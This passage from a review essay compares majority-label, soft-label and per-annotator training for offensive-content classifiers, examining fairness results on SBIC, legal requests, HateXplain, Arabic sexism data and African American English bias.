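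The next step is to compute soft F1 for all posts not about disabled people and divide the lower of the two scores by the higher. If the model gets 0.91 on those posts, the ratio is 0.82/0.91, or 0.90. A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on both sets of posts.

This gives one ratio for every combination of group and label. To combine the ratios for one label, Kurniawan and colleagues use a weighted generalised mean,

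(Σ *w* *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *s* is a group's ratio, *w* is its weight and the exponent *p* sets how much low ratios count. With *p* = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. If two equally weighted groups have ratios of 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.70 when *p* is 1, 0.54 when *p* is −10, and 0.84 when *p* is 10. A strongly negative exponent makes the score depend almost entirely on the worst-off group. They then average over the labels in the same way. For the main SBIC result, they set *p* to 1 and weighted all groups and labels equally, so "maybe" counts as much as "offensive".

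The result is neither a false positive rate gap nor an equal opportunity gap. Because the smaller score is always the numerator, the ratio doesn't show whether the model did worse on posts about the group or on the others. F1 also depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive posts and flags 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. If abuse makes up half of the posts about one group and a tenth of those about another, the classifier's ordinary F1 is 0.84 for the first and 0.59 for the second. The ratio is 0.70, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

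### Little change on offensive posts

These SBIC scores are out of 100 and averaged over three training runs. Performance is soft F1 over all posts and labels. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from majority labels.

| Training method | OLMo 2, performance | OLMo 2, fairness | RoBERTa, performance | RoBERTa, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.3 | 45.7 | 77.8 | 42.9 |
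| Repeated labelling | 78.9* | 46.0 | 78.7* | 41.9 |
| Soft labels | 78.3* | 46.3 | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 78.6* | 44.2 | 78.1 | 43.1 |
| Maximising soft F1 | 79.6* | 42.6 | 79.1* | 39.2* |

Keeping disagreement significantly improved performance in six of the eight comparisons. Fairness changed significantly in only one, falling from 42.9 to 39.2 when RoBERTa was trained to maximise soft F1. That method can lead a model to put all its probability on the most common label.

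Soft labels raised the fairness score over majority labels by 0.6 points for OLMo 2 and by 5.6 for RoBERTa. The larger RoBERTa gain is likely due to training settings. Repeated labelling has the same ideal predictions as soft labels, but its fairness score with RoBERTa was 41.9, slightly below that of majority labels. Kurniawan and colleagues tuned RoBERTa separately for each method, looking only at overall performance. The resulting learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, was the same for majority labels and repeated labelling but about 30 times higher for soft labels. OLMo 2 used the same default settings throughout, and scored 45.7 with majority labels, 46.0 with repeated labelling and 46.3 with soft labels.

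Three training runs are also too few to settle the matter. For RoBERTa with soft labels, the significance test found no reliable change in fairness, but the paper's 95% interval for the effect size extends from 2 to 53 standard deviations, which excludes zero. Both calculations resample the training runs, so neither accounts for chance in which posts were available for evaluation. Only 58 of the 4,698 evaluation posts concerned people's bodies and 112 concerned disability, but each category makes up a seventh of the fairness score. A modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

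The evaluation also treats the annotators' vote shares as the right answer. Kurniawan and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem to favour models trained on disagreement, but note that majority labels beat many such methods under the same kind of evaluation in their earlier work. The SBIC annotators were mostly White, which is a larger problem for measuring group bias. A model could match their votes equally well on posts about every group and still miss attacks that the targets would recognise.

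### A clear gain on legal requests

On TAG, most of the methods that keep disagreement improved both scores:

| Training method | OLMo 2, performance | OLMo 2, fairness | RoBERTa, performance | RoBERTa, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 64.4 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| Repeated labelling | 70.4* | 72.8* | 71.5* | 72.8* |
| Soft labels | 69.0* | 72.2* | 70.6* | 72.3* |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 66.3* | 68.9* | 70.7* | 71.1* |
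| Maximising soft F1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 70.4 |

Soft labels raised the fairness score by 9.9 points for OLMo 2 and 5.0 for RoBERTa. Unlike the RoBERTa result on SBIC, these gains can't be explained by tuning, because repeated labelling gives nearly the same improvement and OLMo 2 had identical settings for every method.

Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that the outvoted lawyers are often specialists in less common areas of law that certain groups of clients need more than others do. They have not tested this, but it is plausible. If an older tenant writes about an eviction, most lawyers might mark only housing law, while an elder law specialist might also mark elder law. Both answers can be right because a request can involve several areas, but a majority vote discards the specialist's answer.

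Votes on offensive posts are less likely to work this way, because the outvoted annotators can include people who excuse racism as well as people who know the dialect. Keeping all their votes won't consistently help the group.

Part of the TAG gain may also come from scoring fairness as a ratio. If soft F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.50 for one group and from 0.60 to 0.70 for everyone else, the ratio improves from 0.67 to 0.71 although the gap is still 0.20. Kurniawan and colleagues report that the noticeable differences for individual groups and labels followed the trend in overall performance. Some of the groups are also very small. The comparison for LGBTQ+ clients uses 29 requests from people in that group and eight from people outside it.

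### Changing how much each group counts

Kurniawan and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights on SBIC were arbitrary, so they repeated the comparison with 10,000 random settings. These varied the weights for the groups and labels, and used exponents between −15 and 15. For most combinations of model and method, in more than 70% of the settings, majority labels were not significantly fairer. The lowest share, for RoBERTa trained to maximise soft F1, was still above 60%. The methods that keep disagreement were significantly fairer than majority labels in at most about a quarter of settings.

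These settings are not fully independent, because each reweights results from the same three runs. A third of the exponents were above 5, where the score mostly reflects the groups that the model already handles best. Majority labels were almost never significantly fairer in that range, but Kurniawan and colleagues say that nobody seems to use such a measure in practice. If majority labels were "not fairer" in 70% of all settings, they must have been "not fairer" in about 55% of the remaining two-thirds.

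The benefit of soft labels disappears when the fairness measure gives the most weight to the worst-off group. With exponents below −5, majority labels were significantly fairer in about half of the SBIC settings. The paper calls the two approaches "comparable" in this range, but the other half includes settings with no significant difference. Small groups can easily have the lowest ratios by chance, so this is weak evidence that soft labels harm the worst-off group, and it doesn't suggest that they protect it.

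### Amplifying minority votes

To check whether the fairness gain on TAG came from the outvoted lawyers, Kurniawan and colleagues varied how much their votes counted. They raised the number of votes for each label to the power 1/τ before converting the results to shares. The number τ is called the temperature. For a post that two of three annotators call abusive, the share for "abusive" changes like this:

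| Temperature | Calculation | Share for "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2⁴ / (2⁴ + 1) | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2² / (2² + 1) | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 / (2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| 2 | √2 / (√2 + 1) | 0.59 |
| Very high | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.50 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the soft label unchanged. Lower temperatures move it towards the majority label, and higher ones move it towards an equal share for every label that received votes.

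On TAG, fairness was low at low temperatures, rose as the minority votes gained weight, peaked at a temperature of 1 and then levelled off. Overall performance also peaked at 1. So including the minority votes at their actual strength produced the gain, and amplifying them further did not help.

Kurniawan and colleagues ran this test only on the legal data, where soft labels had already improved fairness, so it doesn't show that minority votes contain the same useful information in abuse data.

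### Comparing annotators instead of posts

Other researchers have measured whether a classifier agrees with some annotators more than others. Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, studied how majority voting affects annotators who often disagree with the result. They used Wikipedia comments from the same project as Wulczyn's, with 4,301 annotators and ten labels per comment. They grouped the annotators by how often they differed from the majority. After they removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of annotators, about four people, agreed with the majority every time.

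They then trained logistic regression classifiers on majority labels, on individual labels, and on individual labels together with each annotator's age, gender and education. The table gives their accuracy on a version of the data balanced between clear and contested comments:

| Training data | Tested on majority labels | Tested on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
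| Individual labels | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Individual labels and demographics | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the version with demographics predicted the labels of frequent dissenters better than the other two did. That improvement did not appear when the data were balanced by demographic group instead.

The bias here is a difference in accuracy between annotators who usually side with the majority and those who don't. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can't avoid some of this difference. If an annotator differs from the majority on 30% of comments, even a perfect predictor of majority labels will match that annotator only 70% of the time. Adding annotator demographics can help, but a standard logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs, so an annotator's age or gender shifts the scores of all comments in the same direction. The model therefore can't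 represent a group that objects less to AAE but more to attacks on Black people than other annotators do.

In a follow-up, *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning*, Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019) summarised the comparison as the standard deviation of accuracy across the same kind of annotator groups. It was 0.07 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.04 for one trained on individual labels and demographics. Average accuracy across the groups was 0.68 for both, so any gains for dissenters came with losses for other annotators. Because the second model used both individual labels and demographics, the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

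Newer methods haven't removed this gap. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' labels, including a version of the per-annotator model from *Dealing with Disagreements*. Their 46 datasets included SBIC, the Gab posts and the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*. The more often annotators disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted their ratings. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. So even models trained on dissenters' own labels tend to represent dissenters less accurately than people who agree with the majority. The study deliberately left out demographics, so its result concerns people with unusual opinions rather than any identity group.

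*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared men and women, using a dataset of texts labelled for irony that records each annotator's gender. A model trained on the spread of labels matched both groups' judgements significantly better than a majority-label model did, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model gives one set of probabilities per comment, so it can't match women's judgements on one comment and men's on another.

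They also found, on this and two other datasets, that adjusting an existing majority-label model's output probabilities to match the annotators' vote shares, without retraining, was nearly as good as training on those shares. This fits the argument that ideal soft-label and majority-label classifiers rank posts in the same order. It also suggests that soft labels mainly add a better estimate of how many people would object.

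Van Raalte's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), reports a more favourable result for soft labels. It compares annotator groups by race, and by age and gender combined, using the hate-speech corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues analysed. For each group, van Raalte divided the share of posts the model flagged as hateful by the share the group's labels marked as hateful. A value below 1 means the model flagged a smaller share of posts than the group did.

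| Annotator group | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Asian, Black and Latino | 0.70–0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Women over 40 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Men over 40 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Women under 40 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Men under 40 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

Soft labels hardly changed the gap between White annotators and the three minority groups in Van Raalte's results. White annotators' values were 0.13 to 0.18 higher with majority labels and 0.13 to 0.16 higher with soft labels. Van Raalte concludes that soft labels reduce bias against under-represented annotators, since their values moved closer to 1, but the values rose for every group because the soft-label model flagged more posts.

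Average recall rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and varied less between groups, which suggests a somewhat smaller equal opportunity gap. But accuracy was about the same or slightly lower, so the model must also have flagged more harmless posts. The thesis reports no false positive rates. Lowering the majority-label model's threshold might have had the same effect.

### Learning weights that protect the worst-off group

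Ordinary soft labels count every vote equally. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model to decide how much each annotator's vote should count on each text. If that model gave Ann and Ben a weight of 0.2 each and Cal 0.6, the soft label for the reply would be 0.40 instead of 0.67. Weighting votes this way can reverse the majority's verdict, which changing the temperature cannot do.

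The second model learns its weights from 1,000 texts that have trusted labels and are divided into groups. At each step, the method makes a trial update to the classifier using the current soft labels and measures the updated classifier's loss on each group. It then changes the weights to reduce the highest group loss, and uses the improved soft labels to make the actual update to the classifier. Minimising the worst group's loss is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO.

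They tested it on questions put to chatbots, sorted into 15 categories of misuse, on chatbot responses labelled toxic or not, and on HateXplain. Each text in the first two datasets had labels from three people and three language models. The figures are accuracy percentages, with the average over all groups first and the worst group second:

| Dataset | Majority labels | Ordinary soft labels | Learned weights |
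|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 73.8 / 66.6 | 74.8 / 67.7 | 78.4 / 69.4 |
| Responses | 79.2 / 59.6 | 85.5 / 62.6 | 89.8 / 77.8 |
| HateXplain | 71.4 / 65.0 | 74.3 / 68.8 | 79.2 / 72.5 |

Ordinary soft labels improved the worst group's accuracy by 1.1 to 3.8 points. The gain on HateXplain is larger than the variation between training runs, but the gains on questions and responses are not. Learned weights did better on all three datasets, but they mostly raised accuracy for every group. The gap between the worst group and the average narrowed only on responses, from 19.6 points with majority labels to 12.0. It widened slightly on questions and HateXplain.

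Cheng, Yu and colleagues formed these groups by using an algorithm to sort texts into 15 topics by vocabulary, then splitting each topic by the texts' true labels, so no group is defined by identity or dialect. The closest to an identity group is a topic in the questions data whose most typical words include "gay" and "white", alongside "people", "like" and "feel". The method could be applied to dialect, however. The accuracy for a group of only harmless posts is 100% minus the false positive rate, so making harmless AAE posts a group would push the classifier to stop flagging them.

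Much of the improvement seems to come from the trusted labels and the GroupDRO objective rather than from the annotators' disagreement. With GroupDRO, a majority-label classifier reached 68.2% on the worst group of questions, close to the 69.4% reached with learned weights. On responses, a classifier trained with GroupDRO on only the 1,000 trusted examples reached 67.1%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary soft labels on the full training set of about 28,000. The same approach reached only 54.1% on questions, so the trusted examples alone were not always enough.

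For HateXplain, the researchers added labels from three language models to those from the three human annotators, but the "true" label is the majority vote of the humans alone. If the classifier trained on all six labels, as in the main experiments, the method could have improved just by learning to give the human labels more weight than the models' labels. Because the majority label counts as correct, the result also can't show whether the method recovers the judgement of outvoted annotators.

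Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) found in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* that conventional techniques for making classifiers fairer were ineffective when unfair annotators had biased the consensus labels. Trusted labels can avoid this problem if they don't share the bias. A developer using the method of Cheng, Yu and colleagues to protect AAE speakers would need people who understand the dialect to label the trusted posts.

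## Experiments on contested posts and on dialects

Soft labels change the training target only for contested posts, so any benefit should be easiest to see there. Most studies report one score for the whole test set, so a gain on contested posts and a loss on unanimous ones can cancel out. Two 2026 studies score contested and unanimous posts separately, and one of them also compares Arabic dialects. For African American English, the available evidence comes from studies of other remedies.

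### Contested posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT models on HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". They trained the first model on majority labels and the second on soft labels. The third had a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the heads' probabilities to classify each post. About half of the test posts were contested.

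| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| – majority says "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| – majority says "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| – majority says "normal" | about 57% | about 57% | about 71% |
| Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

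The "normal" row follows from the other accuracies and the number of posts in each category. Boundary posts are those that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and the rest labelled "offensive".

Soft labels made no significant difference on boundary posts or on contested posts that the majority labelled hateful or offensive. The per-annotator model did better than the others on unanimous posts and worse on contested ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods cannot recover the information lost in the majority vote, and that the problem has to be fixed when the labels are collected.

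The accuracy figures can't establish that, because accuracy here means matching the majority label. When three annotators split two to one on a post, even one of those three, picked at random, would match the majority only 67% of the time. This scoring therefore makes a large gap between unanimous and contested posts unavoidable.

On contested posts, the model trained on majority labels matched the outvoted annotator's label 29.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the model trained on soft labels and 30.7% for the model with per-annotator heads. Keeping the outvoted labels in the training data hardly changed this rate.

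The per-annotator model lost accuracy mainly on posts that the majority called offensive. On contested posts that the majority called normal, it was correct about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the other two models. It therefore produced fewer false positives on contested posts, as *Dealing with Disagreements* found on Gab. It is unclear how much abuse the model missed, because the paper doesn't report how many of the misclassified offensive posts the model called normal and how many hateful.

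Averaging the heads may explain part of this pattern. Suppose half of the heads give a post probabilities of 0.6 for "hate speech", 0.3 for "offensive" and 0.1 for "normal", and the other half give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The averages are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so "offensive" comes last even though it is the natural compromise. The heads also had little training data, at most about 435 labels each on average, whereas Gab's annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each.

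The drop in confidence is the clearest difference between the models. When the majority-label model got a boundary post wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, and the per-annotator model gave 0.50. Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but judging calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy on all posts, including those the model gets right. Soft labels and averaged heads both tend to pull probabilities away from 0 and 1. If they also do this on easy posts, lower confidence won't help a moderator find the doubtful ones.

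### Whether boundary disagreements are mistakes

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about whether they misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights with the Jaccard similarity, the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. If Ann highlights "you a mess" and Ben highlights "shut up, you a mess", they share three of the five words, so the similarity is 0.6.

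The average similarity was 0.586 among pairs who gave a boundary post different labels and 0.568 among pairs who gave it the same label, a difference that was not significant. Similarity was at least 0.5 in 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed, and a noticeable group of them had highlighted exactly the same words.

This overlap makes it unlikely that most boundary disagreements arose because one person overlooked the offensive part of the post. It is weaker evidence that annotators hold stable, different standards, because annotators who highlight the only slur in a short post and then choose between "hate speech" and "offensive" almost at random would produce the same overlap. Asking the same people to label the posts again would help to distinguish stable standards from near-random choices.

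Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect one person's misreading. HateXplain also has no demographic information about its annotators, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted annotators belonged to the groups the posts attacked. The experiment therefore shows how three training methods handle disagreement, but not how they affect group bias.

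Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the hate/offensive choice with a scale from 1 to 5, and having members of targeted communities label posts about those communities. They have tested neither proposal. They warn that the second would expose people to abuse aimed at themselves and would require fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

### Arabic comments labelled by speakers of each dialect

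Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had better information about their annotators. They built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, labelled as sexist towards women or not. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect. All nine were nationals of the country whose dialect they labelled, were born there and still lived there.

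The annotators labelled 98.3% of the hidden check items correctly on average, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. They still disagreed with each other on 34.1% of comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist, and another labelled 55%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the check items were clear cases and didn't test how each person judged borderline comments.

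Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic versions of BERT, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator labels. They did this for each dialect separately and for all three combined. Two models, four test sets and two alternatives to majority labels gave 16 comparisons. Their main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sexist comments and the F1 for the rest.

None of the 16 comparisons showed a clear change in macro-F1. Most of the 95% intervals extended two to four points on either side of the estimate, so small gains or losses remain possible. The criterion for choosing the best version of each model also differed for each kind of label, which could hide or create small differences.

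The changes were clearer in how closely the models matched the annotators' vote shares, measured by Manhattan distance. For a yes-or-no label, this distance is twice the difference between the predicted and actual share. The table shows how the distance changed relative to majority-label training for models trained on all three dialects. A negative number means the model matched the vote shares more closely, and an asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

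| Model and training labels | Contested comments | Unanimous comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, soft | −0.258* | +0.104* | −0.007 |
| AraBERT, soft | −0.214* | +0.078* | −0.011 |
| MARBERT, per-annotator | −0.086* | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| AraBERT, per-annotator | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Soft labels moved MARBERT's predictions about 13 percentage points closer to the vote share on contested comments, but about 5 points further from it on unanimous ones. The two effects almost cancelled out because more than two-thirds of the comments were unanimous. Soft labels improved the fit on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, and worsened it on unanimous comments in six.

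A model can produce this pattern without learning which comments people disagree about. Suppose it gives a score of 0.95 to two comments, one that two of three annotators called sexist and one that all three called sexist. If soft-label training lowers both scores to 0.85, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.37 for the contested comment and rises from 0.10 to 0.30 for the unanimous one.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether contested comments received scores closer to 0.5 than unanimous ones did. They measured this with an AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. Soft-label models reached AUCs of 0.604 to 0.664, majority-label models 0.580 to 0.652, and a simple word-based classifier about 0.59. Soft labels therefore helped a little, but not enough to pick out contested comments reliably.

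The result is less encouraging than the one from *Dealing with Disagreements*, where the spread of the heads' predictions followed real disagreement on Gab fairly well. The data may partly explain the difference. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos about subjects such as divorce, women's dress and inheritance, and over-sampled comments that a language model had marked as sexist, so their data probably contain fewer obviously harmless posts, on which agreement is easy to predict.

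The per-annotator models were less consistent. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained them on a single dialect, these models matched the annotators' labels less closely than the majority-label models did on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments. The per-annotator models' output heads tended to agree with one another, even though each had learned from a different annotator's labels.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

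Bazaid and Zubiaga also had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra classify the comments, prompting it with the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples. Its macro-F1 on the combined test set was 0.799, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT trained on majority labels. The scores are close, but the two models erred in opposite directions.

GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 206 of the 1,347 comments as sexist and missed 64 sexist ones. Across the test sets, false positives made up 71% to 86% of its errors, compared with 42% to 58% for the two trained models. It missed 3% to 11% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while the trained models missed 12% to 26%.

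The researchers read 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged and both trained models had classified correctly. Thirty-five gave religious advice or rules about modesty, such as an Egyptian comment describing the hijab as an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these 35 as not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 discussed gender roles, money or law neutrally. The trained models more often missed sexism that contained no insult, such as a Saudi comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise children.

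A platform that chose between these systems by macro-F1 could therefore remove ordinary religious discussion or leave demeaning comments in place, with little sign of either problem in the score. The dataset doesn't record commenters' religion, so it can't show how unequally these errors would affect different speaker groups. One person coded all the errors. That person coded only misclassified comments, so the counts don't show what share of religious comments GPT-5.6 Terra flagged.

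The definition of sexism explains part of the over-flagging. GPT-5.6 Terra's false positives rose from about 206 to 238 with a gender-neutral definition instead of the annotators' own. In the Moroccan data, two annotators labelled 53% to 54% of test comments sexist, and the model's labels matched theirs on 83% to 85% of comments. The third annotator labelled 35% sexist, and the model's labels matched on 73%. The trained models matched all three annotators about equally.

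### Why the Egyptian shortfall is not outsider bias

Most models did worst on Egyptian comments. The table averages the macro-F1 of MARBERT and AraBERT when trained on one dialect at a time:

| Training labels | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | Egyptian minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.760 | −0.02 |
| Soft | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.767 | −0.03 |
| Per-annotator | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.763 | −0.02 |

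Neither alternative to majority labels narrowed the difference. It was small enough to be chance for the trained models but larger for the prompted models, at 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.09 to 0.17 for four language models built for Arabic.

Bazaid and Zubiaga checked two explanations for the shortfall. The Egyptian test set contained fewer sexist and fewer contested comments, but this accounted for at most 0.03 of it. The Egyptian comments were also further from standard written Arabic on average. But within each dialect, only two of the Arabic language models did clearly worse on the most dialectal comments than on the least dialectal ones.

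This is a different problem from outsiders outvoting AAE speakers, because every vote in MuDAS comes from a native speaker of the comment's dialect. The dataset can show whether classifiers work equally well across dialects, but not whether soft labels recover dialect speakers' judgement when most annotators are not native speakers of the dialect.

Dialect and annotator group also always vary together in this design. The Egyptian annotators agreed with one another most often and called the fewest comments sexist. The shortfall could come from the comments, from the models handling Egyptian Arabic less well, or from those three annotators' standards. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators from the other two countries label some of the same comments, which would let them compare dialect speakers with outsiders directly.

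Women were the target group in MuDAS, but only one of the three annotators for each dialect was a woman, so the two men could outvote her on any comment. With only one woman per dialect, though, it is impossible to separate the effect of her gender from that of her personal standards.

### No direct test on African American English found

Searches turned up no study that trains the same classifier on majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator labels and then compares false positives on AAE. Several studies come close, but none shows how a classifier treats posts written in AAE. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on African American annotators' labels but measured its bias on sentences containing identity terms. Kurniawan and colleagues compared soft and majority labels by the group that a post was about, and van Raalte compared them by annotator group.

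Current systems still show the dialect bias that those studies leave untested. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated text in AAE as more toxic than text in standard American English. All 19 also rated AAE text as less professional, and that effect was much larger. *How AI Fails* (2025) found more false positives on AAE than on standard English at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold for everyone would not close the gap.

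### What other remedies achieved on AAE

Earlier attempts to reduce this bias suggest roughly how much soft labels would have to reduce it to be competitive. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several of these methods on the Founta tweets. They combined the "abusive" and "hateful" labels and trained RoBERTa on the relabelled tweets.

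One method trains the classifier together with a simple model whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model captures what dialect alone can predict, which pushes the classifier towards other features. The researchers discard the simple model after training. Another method keeps only the hardest third of the training tweets, those for which the classifier's confidence in the given label stayed lowest during training.

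Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels, partly inspired by Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators judged AAE tweets less harshly when told the likely dialect. They took AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic and asked GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite them in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and on average agreed with 84%.

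| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Simple dialect model alongside | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

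The last two columns come from a separate collection of tweets by people who had reported their race. Those tweets have no toxicity labels, so the columns show how often the classifier flagged each group's tweets, not how often it was wrong.

Relabelling cut false positives on AAE tweets by about a quarter and narrowed the difference in how often African American and white authors were flagged from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7. Keeping only the hardest third of the training data reduced false positives on AAE tweets almost as much, but left the difference between the two groups of authors at 5.3 points because it reduced flags for both. Zhou and colleagues don't report false positive rates for other dialects, so their results don't show how much the gap in false positive rates between dialects changed.

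Relabelling lowered overall F1 from 92.3 to 91.6. Some of that loss may not be real, because the test tweets kept their original labels. If annotators had wrongly labelled an AAE test tweet toxic, the model trained on relabelled data was marked wrong for classifying it as harmless. But the classifiers used to label the rewritten tweets had learned from biased labels, and GPT-3 may have changed the tweets' meaning. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and advise against using it in real systems.

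Relabelling uses a judgement from outside the annotators' votes, so it can change the label of a tweet that every annotator called toxic, which soft labels cannot do.

Evidence on swearwords suggests that this difference matters for AAE. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swearwords in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share of tweets that their classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20% to 30%, while the four kinds of AAE grammar they examined had little effect. If annotators from every background label most tweets with swearwords offensive, there is little disagreement for soft labels to preserve.

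Another option is a classifier specialised for AAE. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) first ran every tweet through an ordinary BERT classifier. If it flagged a tweet that a dialect detector identified as AAE, a second classifier made the final decision. They pretrained this second classifier on unlabelled tweets associated with African American users, then trained it on the AAE tweets in the abuse dataset.

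On the Founta data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, with overall accuracy unchanged at 94.3%. The share of toxic AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 0.1% to 1.6%. Some increase was expected, because the second classifier can remove a flag from an AAE tweet but never add one. The system still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as tweets in standard English, almost exactly the ratio in the annotators' labels (84% and 26%).

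The improvement in false positives is based on very few tweets. The test set had 117 AAE tweets, and annotators had labelled only about 17 of them harmless. Averaged over ten training runs, the false positive rate on these fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, a difference of less than one tweet. On a larger combination of four datasets, with about 35 harmless AAE tweets in the test set, the rate fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, which is also less than one tweet.

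Halevy and colleagues also read the 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one run and judged that the annotators had mislabelled six of them. The annotators had labelled five of those six "toxic", but Halevy and colleagues agreed with the system that they were harmless, so the system's correct answers had been counted as errors.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) had earlier tested adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if a second model can predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation. On the Founta data, the false-positive rate for tweets in African American English (AAE) fell by a little over 3 percentage points for the abusive label and by 0.6 for the hate label.

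These studies used different classifiers, definitions of toxicity and cut-offs for what counts as AAE, so their starting rates differ and their gains are only roughly comparable. Most of the reductions for abusive or toxic labels are between 1 and 5 percentage points. To detect a fall from 17% to 13% four times out of five, researchers would need about 1,250 harmless AAE tweets for each classifier, or fewer if both classified the same tweets. A test of soft labels on 17 tweets would be far too small to reliably detect such a fall.

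Researchers could run such a test on the *Social Bias Frames* data, which include each annotator's labels. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, have already used a classifier to mark which of the posts are in AAE. They trained a model to recognise dialect and offensive language together, and report that this made it fairer to AAE. Their dialect classifier correctly identified 78% of tweets, averaged over AAE and other English, so its errors would make any comparison between dialects less clear. The older detector that Zhou and Halevy used correctly identified 70%.

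Few of the annotators for *Social Bias Frames* were Black, which is a bigger obstacle. The disagreement over most of its contested AAE posts was probably among outsiders, whose labels would also decide whether a flag was a false positive. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label such posts. Each post would need several of them, because members of a community can disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for example, describes varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs within the communities that use them.

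## Models that predict the judgement of a chosen group

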